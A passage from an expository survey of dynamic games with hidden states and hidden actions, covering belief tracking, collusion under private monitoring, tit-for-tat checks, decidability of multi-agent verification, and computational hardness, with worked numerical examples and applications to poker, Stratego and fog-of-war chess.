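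An honest firm passes this test with high probability, whatever the other firm does, and always faces reports that look honest. It can therefore secure nearly its full share of the efficient outcome by telling the truth. Both firms can do this, and no outcome gives both of them more, so every equilibrium of the mechanism must have payoffs close to the efficient ones. The proof doesn't require calculating what anyone believes or assuming that the firms are honest in equilibrium.

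Real players have no mechanism to set prices for them, but their prices are public. Everyone knows from the messages which prices the mechanism would have chosen, so everyone sees any departure at once. If firm 1 departs, firm 2 cuts its price to L for a while and afterwards gets extra sales to compensate for its losses.

The public goods game fits this model if the neighbours' costs change from time to time and the neighbours can talk. Suppose each has a high cost on 10% of mornings in the long run, independently of the other. If the neighbour with the lower cost always cleared the path, and they split the work evenly when their costs were equal, each would earn 0.895 per morning on average. The randomized one-morning equilibrium gives each 0.8, but patient neighbours can get as close to 0.895 as they like.

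### What the efficiency results rest on

Each assumption in Escobar and Toikka's argument serves a different purpose. Under private values, a player's payoff does not depend directly on the others' states, so an honest firm loses nothing when its rival's lies have the same statistics as truthful reports. If firm 2's true cost affected firm 1's profit, such lies could still hurt firm 1. Independence lets the test distinguish suspicious patterns from natural ones. Patience makes players care about the later consequences of failing the test.

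The states must also keep changing, so that every state eventually recurs. With fixed states, equilibrium payoffs in some games do not approach the efficient level, however patient the players are. A very long-lasting state can therefore lead to quite different results from a permanent one, and an analyst who treats a slowly changing cost as permanent may miss most of the possible cooperation.

The weakest part of the theorem is the punishment payoff. Escobar and Toikka assume that the punishers repeat one fixed action while the punished player responds as well as possible. In the changing version of the hiding game, this punishment lowers player 1's payoff only to 0.5, while an opponent who learns from player 1's actions can lower it to 0.4 when q = 2/3. In some games, such as matching pennies, the fixed-action punishment is so mild that the theorem covers no payoffs. In the pricing and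 public goods games, it is as harsh as any punishment can be.

Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015), in *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games*, drop several of these assumptions. Players may see only imperfect signals of one another's actions, their states may be correlated, and their actions may affect how the states change. The researchers look for equilibria in which players report truthfully, and reduce the endless game to a one-period game with transfers. A transfer is a promise of better or worse treatment later, and serves the same purpose as money in an ordinary contract.

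With independent states and private values, Hörner and colleagues show that requiring truthful reports doesn't reduce the payoffs very patient players can achieve, except by limiting how harshly they can punish. If players may withhold their information during punishments, a full folk theorem holds. Correlation between states, which ruled out separate beliefs in earlier sections, helps here. In the 2013 version of their paper, Hörner and colleagues use standard results on mechanism design to prove a folk theorem for correlated states. Athey and Bagwell explain that when firms' costs tend to move together, the group can check each firm's report against the others' and punish a firm whose report is out of line.

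## When past actions are hidden

The firms in Athey and Bagwell's model set prices that everyone can see. But when firms negotiate secret discounts or partners work in separate offices, there is no public record of their actions. Each player knows their own moves but has only some evidence about the others', such as a firm's own sales. If each player's evidence is private, the game has private monitoring.

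### What else there is to guess

Suppose two firms set secret prices every month, and each sees only its own sales. After a bad month, firm 1 has to form beliefs about three things:

- **What firm 2 charged.** A low price would explain the bad month, but so would weak demand.
- **What firm 2 inferred.** That depends on firm 2's own sales, which firm 1 doesn't see.
- **What firm 2 thinks firm 1 charged.** If firm 2 suspects a price cut, it may retaliate even if firm 1 never made one.

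Firm 1 therefore needs a probability distribution over firm 2's whole private history, or at least the parts that affect what firm 2 will do next.

### Secret deviations

After a secret deviation, the other players go on interpreting their evidence as if no one had deviated. The deviator has to work out what the others probably saw, what they wrongly concluded from it, and how they will respond. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the deviator's plan to be optimal even after the deviation, so the analyst has to check that too.

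In *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012) study two firms that set secret prices between 0 and 4. Five customers usually turn up, but with a small probability ε the number is different. Each customer chooses the cheaper firm with probability 0.95, or picks at random if the prices are equal. Each firm sees only how many customers it served. The firms try to collude by each charging 4, but a firm that serves either no customers or five charges 0 for the next period.

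If there are always five customers, one firm serves nobody exactly when the other serves all five, so both firms know when a price war is due. If the number of customers can vary, the firms may disagree about when one is due.

Suppose ε is 0.04, and firm 1 is certain that firm 2 is charging 4. Firm 1 secretly charges 0 and gets one customer. The plan tells it to go back to charging 4, but first it has to explain why so few customers came:

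| What happened | Probability | What firm 2 will charge next |
|---|---|---|
| One customer turned up and chose firm 1 | 0.0038 | 0 |
| Two turned up and one chose firm 2 | 0.0004 | 4 |
| Five turned up and four chose firm 2 | 0.00003 | 4 |

Firm 1 concludes that firm 2 probably served nobody and is about to start a price war. It thinks firm 2 will charge 4 with probability only 0.104, so it no longer wants to charge 4 itself. The plan is therefore not an equilibrium if both firms are known to start at 4, even though the problem arises only after a firm deviates from the plan.

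A little doubt at the start solves the problem. If firm 1 is initially only 99.4% sure that firm 2 is charging 4, it can explain its single customer by the possibility that firm 2 was also charging 0. The customers would then have split at random, and firm 2 probably served several. Firm 1's probability that firm 2 will charge 4 then rises to 0.265, which is enough for firm 1 to follow the plan. The firms could create such doubt with a device that privately tells each how to start, usually but not always giving both the same instruction. The result is called a correlated equilibrium.

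Longer punishments are much more fragile. If production costs nothing, a one-period price war is too mild to deter cheating, so Phelan and Skrzypacz also test a plan with price wars of at least two periods. When customers choose the cheaper firm 90% of the time, this plan is an equilibrium only if the chance of a number other than five is below about 4 in 10 million. At 95%, the limit is about 4 in a billion. In the 90% case, the plan fails after a history with two secret deviations in a row, when a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be fighting or cooperating.

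### Checking tit-for-tat

Even simple strategies are hard to check. Phelan and Skrzypacz take an example from George Mailath and Stephen Morris in which two partners each decide privately whether to cooperate on a project. The project goes well with probability 0.3 if neither cooperates, 0.55 if one does and 0.9 if both do. Each partner privately sees a good or bad result, which is wrong with probability ε. A partner gains 1 if they see a good result and loses 0.4 if they cooperate. The discount factor is 0.9.

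Under tit-for-tat, a partner cooperates if their own last result was good and otherwise defects. If ε is zero, both partners always see the same result, so there are only two situations to check: after a good result and after a bad one. In this case, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

If ε is positive, a partner who gets a bad result has to consider whether the other partner got a good one. The answer depends on the first partner's entire history of actions and results, and there are infinitely many such histories. In a 2008 draft of *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, Phelan and Skrzypacz wrote that, based on the existing literature, "no one knows" whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of any particular version of this game.

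Their method has three steps.

1. **Replace the history with a belief about the other's next move.** A partner who follows tit-for-tat is always about to do one of two things, cooperate or defect. All that matters about the past is the probability that it will be "cooperate".
2. **Find the range of possible beliefs.** Start with every probability from 0 to 1. Apply Bayes' rule for each action a partner might have taken, including deviations, and for each result. This gives one range of beliefs after a good result and another after a bad one. Repeat the calculation from those ranges until they settle.
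3. **Check the ends of each range.** The gain from a deviation is linear in the belief, so if deviating doesn't pay at either end, it doesn't pay in between.

The numbers come from Bayesian updating. Suppose ε is 0.025, and a partner who was certain that both would cooperate gets a bad result. The probability that both results are bad is 0.9 × 0.025² + 0.1 × 0.975² = 0.0956. The probability that only this partner's result is bad is 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0244. The partner therefore believes that the other will cooperate next with probability 0.0244 ÷ (0.0956 + 0.0244) = 0.203.

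In the long run, this probability lies between 0.923 and 0.972 after a good result and between 0.036 and 0.189 after a bad one. Cooperating is worthwhile if the probability is at least 0.704, so both partners are willing to follow tit-for-tat. If ε rises to 0.04, the ranges widen and move toward the middle, and tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium however the game starts.

A lower cost of cooperation can also make partners unwilling to punish. At a cost of 0.357, a partner who began certain and then saw one bad result still puts the chance that the other will cooperate at 0.203, which is too high for defecting to be optimal. A partner who began only 96.4% sure puts that chance at 0.185 after the same result and is willing to defect.

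| Error rate ε | Cost of cooperating | Equilibrium if both are known to start by cooperating? | Equilibrium if both are known to start by defecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.025 | 0.357 | No | Yes |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | No | No |

In the middle row, the only starting point that works with certainty is the one with the lowest payoffs. The partners can again do better with a random start.

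The calculation takes less than a second, so checking a given strategy of this kind is now easy. But the method covers only strategies that switch among a finite number of modes, and the analyst still has to think of a strategy to test.

### Forecasting the forecasts of others

Players who adjust their actions to a continuous estimate don't have a short list of modes. The economist Robert Townsend called the resulting problem "forecasting the forecasts of others". According to *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026), Thomas Sargent then showed that describing the players' beliefs may take infinitely many variables, even when everything is linear and all the randomness is normally distributed.

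Suppose demand is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and firms A and B each get a private reading of it with an independent normal error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. If A's reading is 2, A estimates demand at 1. It therefore expects B's reading to be 1 and B's estimate of demand to be 0.5. It also expects B to put A's estimate at 0.25, and so on. Each of these estimates is a fixed fraction of A's reading, so A only has to remember that one number.

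Once the firms act on their estimates of demand, firm 1's sales depend on firm 2's estimate, through firm 2's hidden price. To learn about demand from its sales, firm 1 therefore has to estimate firm 2's estimate. Firm 2 has the same problem, so the next prices depend on estimates of estimates, and so do the resulting sales. Each month can add another layer of estimates that the earlier layers do not summarize.

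Babichenko avoids the layers of beliefs about beliefs by having players form beliefs about the original sources of randomness. In poker, for example, a player could form a belief about the order of the shuffled cards instead of separate beliefs about each opponent's hand, each opponent's beliefs about other hands, and so on. The order of the cards is fixed and doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

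In a dynamic game, the equivalent of the shuffle is the full sequence of random shocks so far. Babichenko calls a player's estimate of this sequence the noise state. If player 2's estimate is a known linear function of the true shocks, player 1 can apply that function to its own noise state to estimate what player 2 thinks. Repeating this step gives every higher-order belief. The noise state is still a whole path rather than a single number, but a computer can approximate it on a grid of times.

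Secret deviations are also manageable in this setting. The other players keep their rules for turning signals into actions and apply them to whatever signals the deviation produces. Every signal contains normally distributed noise, so no signal is impossible and players never have to decide what to believe after an event of probability zero. Babichenko proves that a solution found this way is a Nash equilibrium, even if a deviating player can use nonlinear strategies.

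The main example is a tug-of-war over a quantity that also moves at random. One player wants it near +1 and the other near −1. Neither sees the quantity or the other's effort, but each gets a private, noisy signal of the quantity. A player's effort therefore moves the quantity and also changes what the opponent thinks the quantity is. Babichenko calls the marginal value of changing the opponent's belief the information wedge. The wedge disappears if players' actions can't influence one another's signals.

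Replacing the two private signals with one shared signal of the same total precision makes both players better off. They gain even if both want the quantity near 0, but the gain is about ten times larger when they want opposite things. Changing the targets doesn't affect the benefit of more accurate estimates, so most of the gain in the competitive case comes from removing the incentive to manipulate beliefs. With a shared signal, the players still can't see each other's efforts, but each can calculate the effort that the other's strategy prescribes.

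Sharing information equally is not always best, however. In another example, the two players have a fixed total amount of precision to divide, and pushing costs one of them a quarter as much as the other. Total costs are lowest when the player with the lower cost of pushing gets all the precision. Even the uninformed player benefits, because the two waste less effort pushing against each other. Giving all the precision to the other player is worst. These are numerical results for particular parameters, and the explicit method depends on quadratic costs and normal noise, so it does not apply to a secret price with five possible customers.

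### Limiting what players remember

Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota take a more general approach in *Dynamic Games with Hidden Actions and Hidden States* (2001). They study players whose hidden actions influence a private state, as when a firm's secret investments build up its capacity. They consider only sequential equilibria in which a player's private information affects that player's actions solely through the current private state. Rivals then need a belief about the firm's current capacity, but not about when it invested. The method misses equilibria in which a player's behaviour depends on older private information.

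Tavafoghi and colleagues let the analyst choose how to summarize each player's private history. Players must be able to update the summary from new observations, and it must predict current payoffs and the other players' summaries as well as the full private history does. The summary can sometimes be very short. For instance, if each player's action completely determines that player's part of the next state, a player needs to remember only their last action and latest signal.

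The summary also has to work after a secret deviation. This is hard to check because the public belief may give probability zero to what the deviator knows is true. In the earlier example of one hidden round, high-cost neighbours never contribute. Suppose a high-cost player 1 secretly contributes, and everyone sees that the path is clear. The public belief rules out a high-cost player 1 who contributed, so player 1 can't condition that belief on their own cost and action to learn about player 2.

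*An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* solves this by computing a separate belief for each player. The belief for player 1 is computed as if player 1 had chosen every action with equal probability while everyone else followed the equilibrium strategies. This gives every action player 1 might have taken a positive probability, so player 1 can plug in the actions it actually took. In the example, this gives the correct probability of 0.1 that player 2's cost is high. Everyone can compute all of these beliefs from common information.

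With these beliefs, the analyst can again work backward from the last period, but there may be no solution. The 2023 paper finds a solution in a version of Alice and Bob's game where Alice gets a bonus of more than 24 for keeping her number. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2 to her, so she always keeps it. With a bonus of only 0.1, Bob would have to choose up with probability 0.39 after a reading of −1 and 0.28 after a reading of 1 to keep Alice willing to randomize. But both readings leave him with the same belief, so a strategy based only on beliefs can't assign them different probabilities. So hiding Alice's action doesn't remove the existence problem that arises when Bob can see it.

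The solution concept is also weaker. In 2018, Tavafoghi and colleagues stated that their method found perfect Bayesian equilibria. In 2023, the same three researchers claimed only Bayesian Nash equilibria for games with public signals, and left perfect Bayesian equilibrium as an open problem. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires each player's plan to be optimal at the start of the game, but not after every possible history. The stronger result holds without public signals, because the common beliefs then follow a fixed course and no public observation can contradict them.

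### Strategies that work whatever players believe

If it's too hard to track everyone's beliefs, players can use strategies that don't depend on them. In ordinary repeated games with private monitoring, this leads to belief-free equilibria, in which players randomize so that each opponent's best response is the same whatever that opponent believes about the other players' private histories. The analyst no longer has to calculate those beliefs, but Phelan and Skrzypacz cite work by Michihiro Kandori showing that a less strict condition can allow higher payoffs in some games.

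Yamamoto extends the idea to games where the state is hidden too. In one example, firms secretly choose how much to produce. They all see the market price, which depends on both their output and hidden demand. A firm that overproduces knows that a low price is partly due to its own extra output, while its rivals attribute it to weak demand.

The firms then have different beliefs about demand, which makes cooperation difficult. If each firm chooses the output it believes is best for the group, the combination may be bad for all of them. Punishment is also difficult, because the most effective punishment may depend on what the punished firm believes.

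Yamamoto's solution has two parts. First, the firms agree on a dummy belief about demand and act as if it were true, even if they privately know better. This barely reduces the payoffs of patient firms because the effect of the initial belief fades, as it did in the pricing game with full support. Second, they design punishments that make a deviation unprofitable in every possible state, so the punishments work even if a firm doesn't know the state and its rivals don't know what it believes.

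These strategies are enough to prove a folk theorem. The theorem requires the public signal to distinguish statistically between different combinations of states and actions, which is a demanding condition. If weak demand and secret overproduction always led to the same distribution of prices, the firms couldn't tell when to punish. The theorem also doesn't cover impatient players or short games.

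### Signals that concern one player at a time

Hidden actions cause much less trouble when the public evidence about each player is separate. Suppose a public signal y has a likelihood that splits into one factor per player:

P(y | a₁, a₂) = f₁(y | a₁) × f₂(y | a₂)

The first factor then cancels from player 1's belief about player 2, so knowing its own hidden action doesn't help player 1 interpret the evidence about player 2. If the players' states are also independent and change independently, the beliefs stay separate, as they do with public actions.

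For example, suppose the neighbours can't see each other clear the path, but everyone can look for footprints at each door. Footprints are visible 90% of the time if that neighbour went out and 10% of the time if not. If low-cost players contribute with probability 20/27 and high-cost players never do, the absence of footprints at player 2's door raises the probability that player 2's cost is high from 0.1 to:

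(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 0.25

Player 1 gets this answer whether or not player 1 went out, even after secretly deviating. Player 1 also knows what player 2 believes about player 1, because the footprints at player 1's door are public. The likelihoods of a clear path, market prices and joint results do not split in this way, so this remedy is unavailable in many economic applications. Even where the remedy works, noisy signals reveal less than public choices, which would have raised the probability to 0.30.

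### When hidden effort is better

Players do not necessarily do better when actions are public, even though such games are easier to analyse. A two-day project with two partners isolates the effect of seeing each other's effort. Both partners think the project is good with probability 0.5. Each day, each partner can work at a cost of 0.1 or rest. A good project succeeds with probability 0.3 on a day when one partner works and 0.6 when both do. A bad project never succeeds. Success is public, gives each partner a payoff of 1 and ends the project. Second-day payoffs count for 60% as much as first-day ones.

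On the second day, working is worthwhile if the probability that the project is good is at least 1/3. If neither worked on the first day, that probability is still 0.5. After one failed effort it is 0.41, and after two it is 0.29. So both will work on the second day unless both worked on the first day.

If effort is public, one partner's total expected payoffs are:

| First-day choice | If the other works | If the other rests |
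|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| Rest | 0.225 | 0.120 |

When effort is public, a partner who expects the other to work would rather rest, because the other will see the shirking, remain more optimistic about the project after a failure than if both had worked, and work again on the second day.

Now suppose effort is hidden, and each partner expects the other to work on the first day. If one secretly rests and the project doesn't succeed, the other thinks two efforts have failed and gives up. The shirker knows only one has failed, but has to continue alone. Resting is now worth 0.162, compared with 0.2 for working. In the only equilibrium, both work on the first day.

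| Effort | Who works on the first day | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Both | 0.40 |
| Public, asymmetric equilibrium | One of the two | 0.35 |
| Public, symmetric equilibrium | Each with probability 1/6 | 0.28 |

In the best joint plan, which is worth 0.46, both work on the first day and, if they have not succeeded, work again on the second, so hidden effort does not eliminate free-riding.

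Two well-known continuous-time models differ in a similar way. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies players who see one another's experiments. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies partners who cannot see one another's effort, and concludes that better monitoring does not necessarily reduce free-riding. The models also differ in who benefits from a success, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of that difference with the effect of hiding actions.

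In the public goods game, suppose the neighbours learn nothing about the first morning, not even whether the path was clear, until the second is over. They then play two separate one-morning games. In the symmetric equilibrium, their joint payoff is 3.20, more than the 3.19 they get when choices are public, because nobody holds back to build a reputation for high costs.

But the best equilibrium with hidden choices is worth only 3.24, while one with public choices is worth 3.40. In the team coordinator's plan, player 2 takes over on the second morning if player 1 stayed indoors on the first. The equilibrium with public choices follows this plan, except that player 2 takes over only if the cost is low. If choices were hidden, player 2 would never learn that player 1 had stayed indoors, and so would not know when to take over.

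## How much computation public actions save

Hidden effort may benefit the players, but it almost never makes a game easier to analyze. Computer scientists measure this difficulty by how fast the computation grows with the size of the problem, and by whether any algorithm can solve it at all. Hiding actions can turn a problem that is very slow to solve into one that no algorithm can solve.

### What a group can bring about

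Engineers who design auctions or communication protocols want to know in advance what the participants could do. A typical question is whether players 1 and 2 can guarantee that some condition always holds, whatever player 3 does. When players see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen, this question is undecidable, even with three players.

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues proved in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (2017) that the problem becomes 2EXPTIME-complete if everyone sees every action. This means that an algorithm can solve it in at most doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and that it is as hard as any other problem with such an algorithm. At n = 5, that is about four billion steps. The problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete when nothing is hidden, so by this measure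 private information about the starting state does not make the problem harder.

The proof depends on a lemma that two histories a player cannot tell apart can differ only in their initial states. They must contain the same actions, because the player would have seen any difference. Nothing random happens after the start in this model, so the initial state and the sequence of actions determine the whole history. The public goods game has four initial states, one for each combination of costs, so at most four histories fit any record of actions, however long the game has run.

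A program with a fixed amount of memory can therefore follow the game by reading the actions one at a time. For each initial state, it stores the state the game would be in now and which players have ruled out that initial state. A player knows a fact if it is true for every initial state the player has not ruled out.

The algorithm searches for strategies among trees that branch on every possible combination of actions. Each point in a tree assigns a player an action for every initial state, and the action must be the same for initial states that the player cannot yet tell apart. A standard procedure determines whether any tree satisfies this condition and achieves the goal. When actions are hidden, the number of histories that a player cannot tell apart can grow without bound, and a fixed amount of memory may not be enough to track them.

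This does not contradict the earlier result that even a single player's long-run average payoff can be impossible to approximate when the player cannot see the state. A lone player's actions are also public, but in that problem the hidden state changes at random and the player's belief can take infinitely many values. Belardinelli and colleagues leave out probabilities, so their players only need to know which starting states remain possible, and there are finitely many sets of starting states.

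Belardinelli and colleagues' definition of knowledge also ignores strategies, which contradicts what they say about one of their examples. Several children can see whether the others have muddy foreheads but cannot see their own. Their father sees everyone, and each round he publicly makes one of two statements. Belardinelli and colleagues write that he can let all the children learn whether they are muddy by making the first statement in round i exactly when child i is muddy. A child who knew this code would learn from it. But by their definition, a child knows something only if it is true in every history that the rules allow and that fits what the child has seen. The rules allow the father to make either statement whoever is muddy, so by that definition the children learn nothing. The logic can describe a joint plan in which the children act on the code, but not the knowledge they would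 get from it.

### Equilibria and a period of private moves

Identifying a Nash equilibrium requires comparing each player's strategy with the alternatives, not just knowing what a group can enforce. *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2017), by the same four researchers, introduces a richer query language that can express this comparison. Its queries are undecidable in general. Public actions make them decidable, but the complexity is non-elementary. Longer queries can require a taller stack of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on), so no fixed stack limits the running time. Again, the problem is already this hard when nothing is hidden.

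The paper attributes the undecidability to players 1 and 2 knowing different things while player 3 can communicate privately with each of them. Public actions remove the private communication but not the differences in knowledge.

*Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) shows that the problem remains decidable if actions can be private up to a fixed date and must be public afterwards. Bidders might collude before an auction, for example. This is plausible because the number of possibilities stops growing once the private actions end. In the public goods game, five hidden mornings would turn four possible starting points into at most 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096. But the guarantee on running time is extremely weak, a tower of exponentials whose height is itself doubly exponential in the size of the system times the length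 of the query.

### Public signals and lists of suspects

*Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (Bouyer, 2017) studies games in which players see a public signal of one another's actions but not the actions themselves. The players know the initial state, and their actions determine every later state. All the uncertainty therefore comes from the hidden actions, whereas in the model with public actions it all comes from the initial state.

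Bouyer studies pure Nash equilibria, in which no player randomizes. If each player gets a different signal, no algorithm can always determine whether such an equilibrium exists, even with three players who each either succeed or fail at a goal. The problem becomes decidable if all players see the same signals and those signals show who has succeeded. For a broad class of goals that depend on what happens infinitely often, the problem is then in EXPSPACE, meaning that an exponential amount of memory is enough to solve it. It is also EXPTIME-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

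The algorithm replaces the original game with a contest between two imaginary players, Eve and Adam. Eve proposes what everyone should do, and Adam looks for a deviation that would benefit the player who makes it. For each player, the contest must keep a list of the states the game could be in if that player had deviated. These lists are enough because a Nash equilibrium has to withstand only one deviator at a time, but they can make the contest exponentially larger than the original game.

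In Bouyer's example with three players, a green signal means that player 1 or player 3 has deviated. Player 2 cannot tell which, but players 1 and 3 can, because each knows whether they deviated themselves. Player 2 therefore has to choose a single action that works as part of the punishment in either case, while the innocent player can choose a punishment that depends on who deviated. If actions were public, every player would know who deviated.

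Even with a shared signal, no algorithm can always tell whether there is an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range if payoffs are long-run averages and a player's payoff can depend on that player's own hidden actions. This is true even with only two players.

| Problem | Private actions or signals | Public actions or signals |
|---|---|---|
| What a group can enforce | Undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
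| Queries about Nash equilibrium in the richer language | Undecidable | Decidable, but non-elementary |
| Whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists, for goals that everyone can check | Undecidable | In EXPSPACE and EXPTIME-hard |

None of these algorithms would find the symmetric equilibrium of the public goods game, because its players randomize. Bouyer notes that in games on graphs, it is often undecidable whether a randomized equilibrium exists. Most of the work she cites assumes that players see the whole state.

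### Learning from other people's guesses

Hidden actions can make inference hard even if nobody is trying to mislead anyone. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies people who each have a private clue about the same fact. In every round, each person announces the answer they currently think best and hears only the answers of their neighbours in a network. They are honest and do not try to influence later rounds, so they only have to apply Bayes' rule.

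By the third round, this is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm. Approximating the belief does not help, because it is hard even to tell whether a person should be almost certain of one answer or of the opposite one.

A small example based on their proof shows where the computation comes from. Anna, Ben and Carl each get a clue about a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Each clue is "yes" with probability 0.5 if the true answer is yes, and 0.1 if it is no. They announce their clues. Three go-betweens, who have no clues of their own, each hear a different pair of these announcements. One "yes" outweighs one "no", so a go-between announces "yes" after hearing at least one "yes". An observer hears only the go-betweens, who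 all announce "yes".

At least two of the original clues must then have been "yes", which is true of four of the eight possible combinations. These four have a total probability of 0.5 if the answer is yes and 0.028 if it is no, so the observer should assign "yes" a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.528 = 0.95.

With 40 clues, there would be about a trillion combinations to check. The observer's belief depends largely on the smallest number of "yes" clues that could explain all the announcements. Finding that number is equivalent to finding the fewest junctions in a town that need guards for every road to have a guard on at least one end. This is vertex cover, a standard NP-hard problem.

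If the observer could also hear Anna, Ben and Carl, the observer would not need to search, because each clue would contribute its own factor to Bayes' rule. Hązła and colleagues call a network transitive if everyone hears the people their neighbours hear. Public actions are the extreme case, in which everyone hears everyone. In a transitive network, an observer can keep a separate list of possible clues for each person, much as players in a game with public actions can keep separate beliefs about one another's private states.

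Let n be the number of people, M the number of possible clues, m the number of possible answers and A the number of possible announcements. Ignoring constant factors, the paper's general algorithm takes n² × M²ⁿ⁻¹ × m × A steps, and its transitive algorithm takes n² × M² × m × A. With 20 people and two possible clues, two answers and two announcements, that is about 880 trillion steps for the general algorithm and 6,400 for the transitive one.

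The hardness result concerns the worst case. Hązła and colleagues use specially constructed networks and clues that would rarely occur, and they leave open whether typical cases are hard. The same four researchers later proved a stronger worst-case result in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018). They show that in later rounds the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems much harder than those in NP.

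Hidden states can require just as much computation even when no actions are hidden. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best expected payoff for a single decision-maker who cannot see the state is also PSPACE-hard.

Nor is a calculation that is quick for a computer always easy for people, as the overcounting in the London experiment showed.

### Letting players forget

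When an exact equilibrium is out of reach, an analyst can look for an approximate one, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, do this for endless games by letting players remember only the last ℓ pieces of public information and the last ℓ pieces of their own private information. The shortened game has finitely many states and actions, so it has an equilibrium. They prove that its strategies also form an approximate equilibrium of the original game under five assumptions:

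1. Fixed rules govern how new public and private information arrives.
2. The public belief is strategy-independent.
3. Using only the last ℓ pieces of public information changes the public belief by at most f(ℓ).
4. Shortening the private histories changes the probabilities of the next piece of public information by at most g(ℓ).
5. Shortening both kinds of history changes any player's private belief by at most h(ℓ).

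The quantities f, g and h must all shrink to zero as ℓ grows. If r is the largest payoff in a single period and δ is the discount factor, the terms in their theorem add up to:

ε = 2r × [4f(ℓ) + h(ℓ) + 4δg(ℓ)] ÷ (1 − δ)²

The second assumption excludes the public goods game and every other game in which signalling matters. The other assumptions can also be hard to satisfy. In Sang and Maheshwari's example, everyone sees a noisy signal of a hidden state, and the players' private states are drawn afresh every period. In this case g is zero, and f and h both equal αˡ, where α must be below 1. α is the most that the current hidden state can change the probabilities for the next one, multiplied by the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same signal in two different states.

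The demand and sales probabilities from the pricing game fail this test. Demand stays the same with probability 0.9, so the current state can change next month's probabilities by 0.8. At the high price, weak sales are three times as likely in a slump as in a boom. This gives α = 2.4. The firms' initial beliefs still fade in that game, which shows that the test, though sufficient, is far from necessary.

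If demand stayed the same with probability only 0.55, α would be 0.3. With δ = 0.9 and payoffs of at most 1 per period, remembering eight periods would reduce ε to about 0.07, compared with a total payoff of up to 10. But the shortened game could still be enormous. If each period adds one of two public signals and one of two public actions, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible public memories. A player with two possible private states per period has 2⁸ = 256 possible private memories. A prescription has to specify an action for each private memory, so with two actions there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible prescriptions.

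In this example an analyst could avoid the problem, because old private states don't affect anything later. A player needs to remember only the latest private state, which leaves four prescriptions. This shortcut doesn't work when old private information still matters.

In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) find that sharing information makes it "quasi-efficient" for programs to learn to play by trial and error, meaning that learning takes more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time. According to Sang and Maheshwari, an earlier version of this work compresses the public information but not the private information, covers games with a fixed end, and requires observations to remain informative enough about the state. Sharing more information does not by itself stop the amount of computation and data from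 growing exponentially with the number of players, and Liu and Zhang leave open how to prevent that growth.

### Poker, Stratego and chess in the fog

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and all the betting is public. There are 52 × 51 ÷ 2 = 1,326 possible hands. A program can keep one weight per possible hand for each player, or 2,652 weights in total. After a bet, it updates the bettor's weights by Bayes' rule, as in the public goods game. The number of weights stays the same however long the betting goes on.

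The two hands are not quite independent, since the players cannot hold the same card, so the program ignores pairs of hands that overlap. A player who sees their own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, or 990 once the five shared cards are on the table. The program must still work out how a sensible opponent would bet with each hand, so the fixed-point problem remains, but the beliefs in it are small enough to write down.

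Other games also have public moves but many more private states.

| Game | One player's private information | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em | 2 cards | 1,326 |
| Omaha poker | 4 cards | 270,725 |
| Bridge | 13 cards | 635 billion |
| Stratego | Arrangement of 40 pieces | 1.4 × 10³³ |

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of 12 kinds at the start. Both players then see every move, but a piece's identity usually stays hidden until it fights. Seven of the pieces, six bombs and a flag, can never move. If all arrangements are equally likely, seeing one particular piece move rules out 7/40 of them. That leaves about 1.2 × 10³³, still far too many to list with a probability for each. Keeping a separate belief about each piece would be inaccurate, because a player has only one marshal, and finding it in one place rules it out everywhere else.

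Fog-of-war chess has the opposite problem. Players know the starting position exactly, but the possibilities multiply with each hidden move because players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. Black cannot see any of White's 20 possible first moves. By Black's second turn, White could have played about 445 different pairs of moves on average, although Black may be able to rule some out.

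Black also has to consider what White has seen. In poker, both players can write down the same list of possible deals, and all their beliefs about each other's hands concern that list. In fog-of-war chess, Black may think a position is possible. In that position, White might consider another position possible that Black has already ruled out, and the chain can continue from there. A list of everything either player might need to consider would have to include every position in such a chain. When actions are public, every history in the chain contains the same actions.

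Programs have beaten leading human players at all three games, so both difficulties can be overcome. But a program for Stratego or fog-of-war chess cannot use the complete lists that work for hold'em, and has to rely on samples or learned approximations. Revealing every move would turn fog-of-war chess into ordinary chess, whereas Stratego's moves are already public and its players still face 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces.
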